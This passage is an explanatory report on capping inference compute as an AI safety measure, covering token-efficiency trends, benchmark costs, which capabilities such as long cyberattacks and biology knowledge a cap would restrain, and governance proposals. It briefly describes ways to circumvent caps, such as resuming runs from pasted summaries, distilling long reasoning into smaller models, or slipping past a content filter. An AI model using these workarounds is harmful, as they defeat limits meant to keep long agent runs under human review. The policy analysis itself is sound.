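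Epoch AI reports that the number of output tokens needed to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, fell nearly ninefold in eight months. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The saving in computation was probably smaller, because GPT-5.2 likely uses more computation per token than a "mini" model.

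This seems to contradict the table above, which shows no clear efficiency gain on FrontierMath. But McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort and counted tokens only on the problems each one solved. Their method would miss most of the reduction in tokens when a newer model can match an older one's score at low effort.

Prices provide broader evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used, so the cost of long reasoning was included even when the price per token was low. The table covers models that offered the best score for their price when they were released.

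| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval | Yearly gain at a fixed cost (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 0.9 |

The cost seems to have fallen fastest in mathematics, but the intervals overlap, and the one for software repair includes a possible rise. Prices also fall because of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the saving in computation, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was 3.3-fold a year in mathematics and 3.2-fold in science, nearly the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)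 notes that this is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient.

Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures use the price per token, so they leave out the growth in the number of tokens that models use. The lower estimates are more relevant to questions about inference compute.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. About half of the yearly progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, compared with only about 15% of the progress in mathematics.

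That is surprising, since mathematics usually gains the most from extra compute. In the same data, a given percentage increase in cost was associated with a gain about 2.6 times as large in mathematics as in science, measured in logits. But mathematics scores also rose so quickly at a fixed cost that higher spending explains only a small part of their progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, because it can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run. Reinforcement learning, which trained models to use long reasoning in mathematics, may therefore also have reduced how much reasoning they need for a given problem.

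### How a fixed cap loosens

In a hypothetical example, a cap allows one million tokens per task, and the tokens needed for any given task halve each year.

| Tokens needed today | After one year | After three years | After five years | Fits under the cap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2 million | 500,000 | 125,000 | 2 years |
| 30 million | 15 million | 3.8 million | 940,000 | 5 years |
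| 1 billion | 500 million | 125 million | 31 million | 10 years |

If the number of tokens a task needs halves every year, the task will fit under the cap after log₂(tokens needed / cap) years. AISI's simulated 20-hour cyberattack, which took at least 30 million tokens, would fit after about five years. If the number of tokens fell to a third each year instead, the attack would fit after about three.

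If the tokens needed for a task halved each year, the longest task that fits under the same token cap would become 2 to 2.7 times as long each year, according to AISI's fitted law relating tokens to human working time. This estimate doesn't cover how reliably a model would complete such tasks.

The halving couldn't continue forever, because writing out the finished work also takes tokens. At ten tokens a line, a program of 16,000 lines, about the size of the biology toolkit in MirrorCode, takes roughly 160,000 tokens just to write out. Better reasoning couldn't bring a program of that length under a cap of 100,000 tokens.

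## Which capabilities would a compute cap restrain?

A cap restrains a capability when the model needs more tokens than the cap allows and nothing outside the model can make up the difference. Three questions give a first estimate for any capability:

1. What is its compute floor? If the cap is below the floor, the model can't do the task at all.
2. How steep is its curve above the floor? On a steep curve, even a cap well above the floor lowers the success rate. On a flat curve, it changes little.
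3. Can outside checking or information take the place of the model's own compute? A search engine, a calculator or a knowledgeable person may supply what the missing tokens would have produced.

In AISI's tests, completing a simulated 20-hour cyberattack took at least about 30 million tokens, and most of the models tested kept improving well beyond that. A cap of one million tokens would therefore stop those models from carrying out the attack alone, but a skilled attacker could still use a model for individual steps and do the rest by hand. The same cap would have almost no effect on closed-book questions about dates, because a model can answer them in a few tokens and gains almost nothing after one or two thousand. A search engine could also supply the date.

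Some outside help makes extra tokens more useful instead of replacing them. A calculator saves a model a page of written arithmetic. A proof checker saves much less, since the model still has to find the proof, but it lets the model make good use of millions of tokens. A compute cap therefore restrains a model more when it has a proof checker than when it doesn't.

### Caps of 10,000, 1 million and 100 million tokens

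The table is for a cap that counts every token the model reads or writes, including text that the software resends at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, an agent can take four steps under a cap of 10,000 tokens, 44 under a cap of one million and about 450 under a cap of 100 million. Replacing old turns with a summary when the transcript reaches 130,000 tokens, as the scaffold of McFadyen and colleagues does, raises the number of steps under the 100 million cap to about 1,500.

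The entries are for current frontier models working without human help. "Measured" entries are based on tests with known token counts, and "inferred" entries are estimates from costs, other budgets or similar tasks.

| Task | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that takes a person several days | Blocked (measured) | Nearly always blocked (measured) | Weakened (measured) |
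| Search for a new proof | Blocked (inferred) | Nearly always blocked (inferred) | Weakened (inferred) |
| Expert mathematics problem with a short answer | Weakened (inferred) | Almost unaffected (measured) | Unaffected (inferred) |
| Short programming task | Weakened if hard (measured), otherwise unaffected (inferred) | Unaffected (inferred) | Unaffected (inferred) |
| Factual answer without search | Almost unaffected (measured) | Unaffected (inferred) | Unaffected (inferred) |
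| Short health advice | Almost unaffected (inferred) | Unaffected (measured) | Unaffected (inferred) |
| Short persuasive message | Probably unaffected (inferred) | Probably unaffected (inferred) | Probably unaffected (inferred) |

A cap of 10,000 tokens would allow an ordinary amount of reasoning on a single question. Inspect, AISI's testing software, gives older Claude models a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens at medium effort, 16,000 at high and 32,000 at maximum. The same cap would severely limit an agent, which can use up 10,000 tokens by reading a few files.

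A 10,000-token cap also weakens some answers that are short but need a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved far fewer contest programming problems when it used about 8,000 tokens with thinking off than when it ran at maximum effort. In the laboratory test by Weston and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 needed far more than 10,000 tokens to give its most reliable answers. The cap may therefore worsen advice that depends on careful scientific judgement, even if it doesn't affect ordinary health advice.

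A cap of one million tokens would leave enough for nearly any single question. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier within that limit. The cap would reduce performance on longer software jobs, since AISI found clear gains beyond one million tokens on two software benchmarks. A few multi-day projects might almost fit, such as the robotics task in SWE-Marathon, where successful runs used about two million tokens.

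For new proofs, the prices in the Erdős experiment give a minimum token count. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest success cost $47. Output tokens cost $50 per million and input tokens cost less, so it used at least 940,000 tokens. It almost certainly used over a million, because the model also had to read Lean's replies. The same calculation gives minimums of 3 to 12 million tokens for the cheapest successes on the other four problems. These could have used far more if most of their tokens were input that the model reread at a lower price, so even a cap of 100 million tokens might have stopped some of them.

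A cap of 100 million tokens would affect very little everyday use. It would limit the largest MirrorCode projects, some long cyberattacks, and methods that write large numbers of candidate programs, such as the one used by the system that outscored the best human at the 2026 informatics olympiad. The cap will limit all of these uses less as models need fewer tokens for the same work.

Agents in these tests carried on from a summary when their transcripts grew too long. A user could get around a limit on each run by pasting such a summary into a new run, so the limit is effective only if someone counts total use across runs.

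Counting tokens also isn't quite the same as counting compute. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. A regulator who wanted to limit compute with a token cap would have to adjust the cap for each model, or developers could comply by using fewer tokens that each take more compute.

### Hazardous biological knowledge

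The three questions suggest that a compute cap would do little to restrain dangerous capabilities that consist mainly of knowing something, and more to restrain those that consist mainly of carrying out a long project. Biology is a useful test case because evaluators have measured models' knowledge of it in detail.

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reports six models' scores at low and high effort on LAB-Bench, a test of practical skills in biology research. LAB-Bench covers general biology rather than specifically hazardous knowledge, so these scores are only indirect evidence.

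| Model | Low effort | High effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | 59.7% | 63.7% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 57.2% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 64.4% | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 56.9% | 59.2% | 2.3 |

On LAB-Bench, every model kept at least 89% of its high-effort score at low effort. High effort still added 4.0 points on average, compared with 6.1 on a set of olympiad problems, and GPT-5 gained more on LAB-Bench than on any of the six other science tests in the same comparison. LAB-Bench tests more than recall, and the parts that require working through data or a procedure may account for much of the improvement.

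A small comparison also covers rarer knowledge. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has a benchmark called World Class Bio, with 96 open questions that only a handful of specialists can answer. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%. A Pro setting normally means more compute; OpenAI (2026), for example, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel compute added. But the Pro score has a margin of 3.8 points, so the true gain could be much smaller than seven points.

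Newer models know more than older ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model scores of 68% on World Class Bio and about 54% on a test of practical virology, both higher than the score of any human expert who took the tests. The report does not compare scores at different effort levels. Judging by the older results, a low compute cap would reduce these scores by a few points and leave most of the model's knowledge in place.

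Extra inference compute can help more when a problem involves analysing data, but a better model may help even more. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a test in which models analyse attached data files. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning level and 31.5% in Pro mode. GPT-5 had scored below 5% on the original version of the benchmark. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between the models is far larger than the gain from Pro mode.

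Developers' safety tests tend to measure capabilities that a compute cap would hardly restrain. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological risk evaluations published by three companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Someone who saw only these results could conclude that limiting compute has almost no safety value, because few of the tests involve a long series of steps.

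A human user can also supply many of those steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without training in biology up to 13 hours to work on biosecurity problems on paper or on a computer. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI assistance consistently did better than novices who had only internet search, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. A user can divide a problem into short questions and carry the answers forward, so a cap on the compute for each answer would probably restrain them much less than it would an agent working alone.

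### What governance proposals ask for

Current rules mostly use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law uses 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that extra inference compute can make a model trained below such a threshold perform as well as one trained above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute.

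The example depends on an estimate that ten times as much inference compute is worth between three and ten times as much training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute is four tenfold increases, so it would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training compute. At the low end, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's.

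Ord notes that performance often plateaus before inference compute has increased that much. The exchange rate is also an average, and evidence from different domains suggests that it varies enormously. Four tenfold increases in inference compute may greatly improve proof search but barely improve recall. A threshold on training compute should therefore remain a better guide to what a model knows than to what it can do when it runs for a long time.

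Ord doesn't think regulators should abandon training thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. One option in the report is to add a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute. Another is to regulate models based on their measured capabilities, using tests that allow large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

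*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget users can set for each call to a model. Regulators could verify the declaration through signed technical specifications and audit logs. Developers would also have to test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The paper's main example is DeepSeek R1, which matched o1's reported performance although its training used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold.

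A declared token limit for each call would be a poor guide to how much compute an agent can use. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, models could use 16,000 reasoning tokens per call but up to 30 million tokens in a whole run. A developer could truthfully declare the 16,000-token limit while its customers ran agents that used 30 million. Caparelli Piochi recognises that an agent may make hundreds of calls and that testing single calls does not show what it can do. Declaring and testing a token budget for the whole task as well would address this.

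AISI advises testing models at several budgets and publishing the whole curve. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI argues that such a change could take a model past a threshold for dangerous capability. It also wants evaluators to disclose every limit on tokens, turns, time and cost. It is working on "minimum informative budgets", which an evaluator would find by raising the budget until the range of tasks the model can solve stops growing.

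McFadyen and colleagues add that the high end of the curve matters because it indicates what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low end matters because it indicates what someone with little money could do.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows performance at different effort levels instead of a single score. For an August 2026 update to these models, OpenAI tested dangerous capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound, and everyday safety behaviour at the lowest setting, which is the one most users have.

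These proposals would tell regulators what a model can do with more compute, but none of them would stop anyone from using it.

### Is a cap a good safety measure?

The best argument for a cap is that it limits long runs with little supervision. Dangerous projects that take a skilled person several days need a large minimum amount of compute, so a cap can block them without affecting ordinary questions. A forced stop also lets a person review what an agent has done and decide whether it should continue.

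Another argument comes from Ord's analysis of misuse. Someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks doesn't have to pay for high inference compute across millions of requests, so they can spend 100,000 times the usual amount on one problem. A cap would limit such concentrated spending without most users ever noticing.

The main objection to a cap is that useful work needs as much compute. Agents that need tens of millions of tokens to attack a network use methods similar to those of agents that rebuild software or look for security flaws to be fixed. OpenAI's testing suggests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, a cap could hinder defenders more than attackers, at least for now.

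A regulator could exempt vetted users from a compute cap. OpenAI already reserves its models' most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. An exemption would preserve much of the useful work, but safety would then depend heavily on the vetting, which would also burden mathematicians and programmers whose projects carry no particular risk.

A token cap also restricts harmful and harmless requests of the same length equally. Content-based safeguards can distinguish between them, though imperfectly. In SecureBio's tests after release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The failures on high-risk prompts are a good reason to add other protections, but a token cap would add little because a short answer can contain the hazardous information. A cap makes more sense as a second barrier against long cyberattacks,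 which an attacker couldn't complete just by getting past a content filter once.

Supporters could reply that a cap can be worthwhile even if it is temporary or incomplete. Ord points out that if the first human-level systems are very expensive to run, policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they transform society. A cap with an exemption for researchers might deliberately create a similar period for study. That period would be short if the number of tokens needed for a given task kept halving every year, unless regulators lowered the cap to match.

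The hardest part of a compute cap is enforcing it. A company that hosts a model can count tokens and stop a run, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore the limit. Unlike training, inference doesn't need one enormous data centre, so Ord expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls on chips to become less effective. If the cap applied only to customers, developers could also get around it by using long reasoning internally and distilling the results into a model that might run well under the limit.
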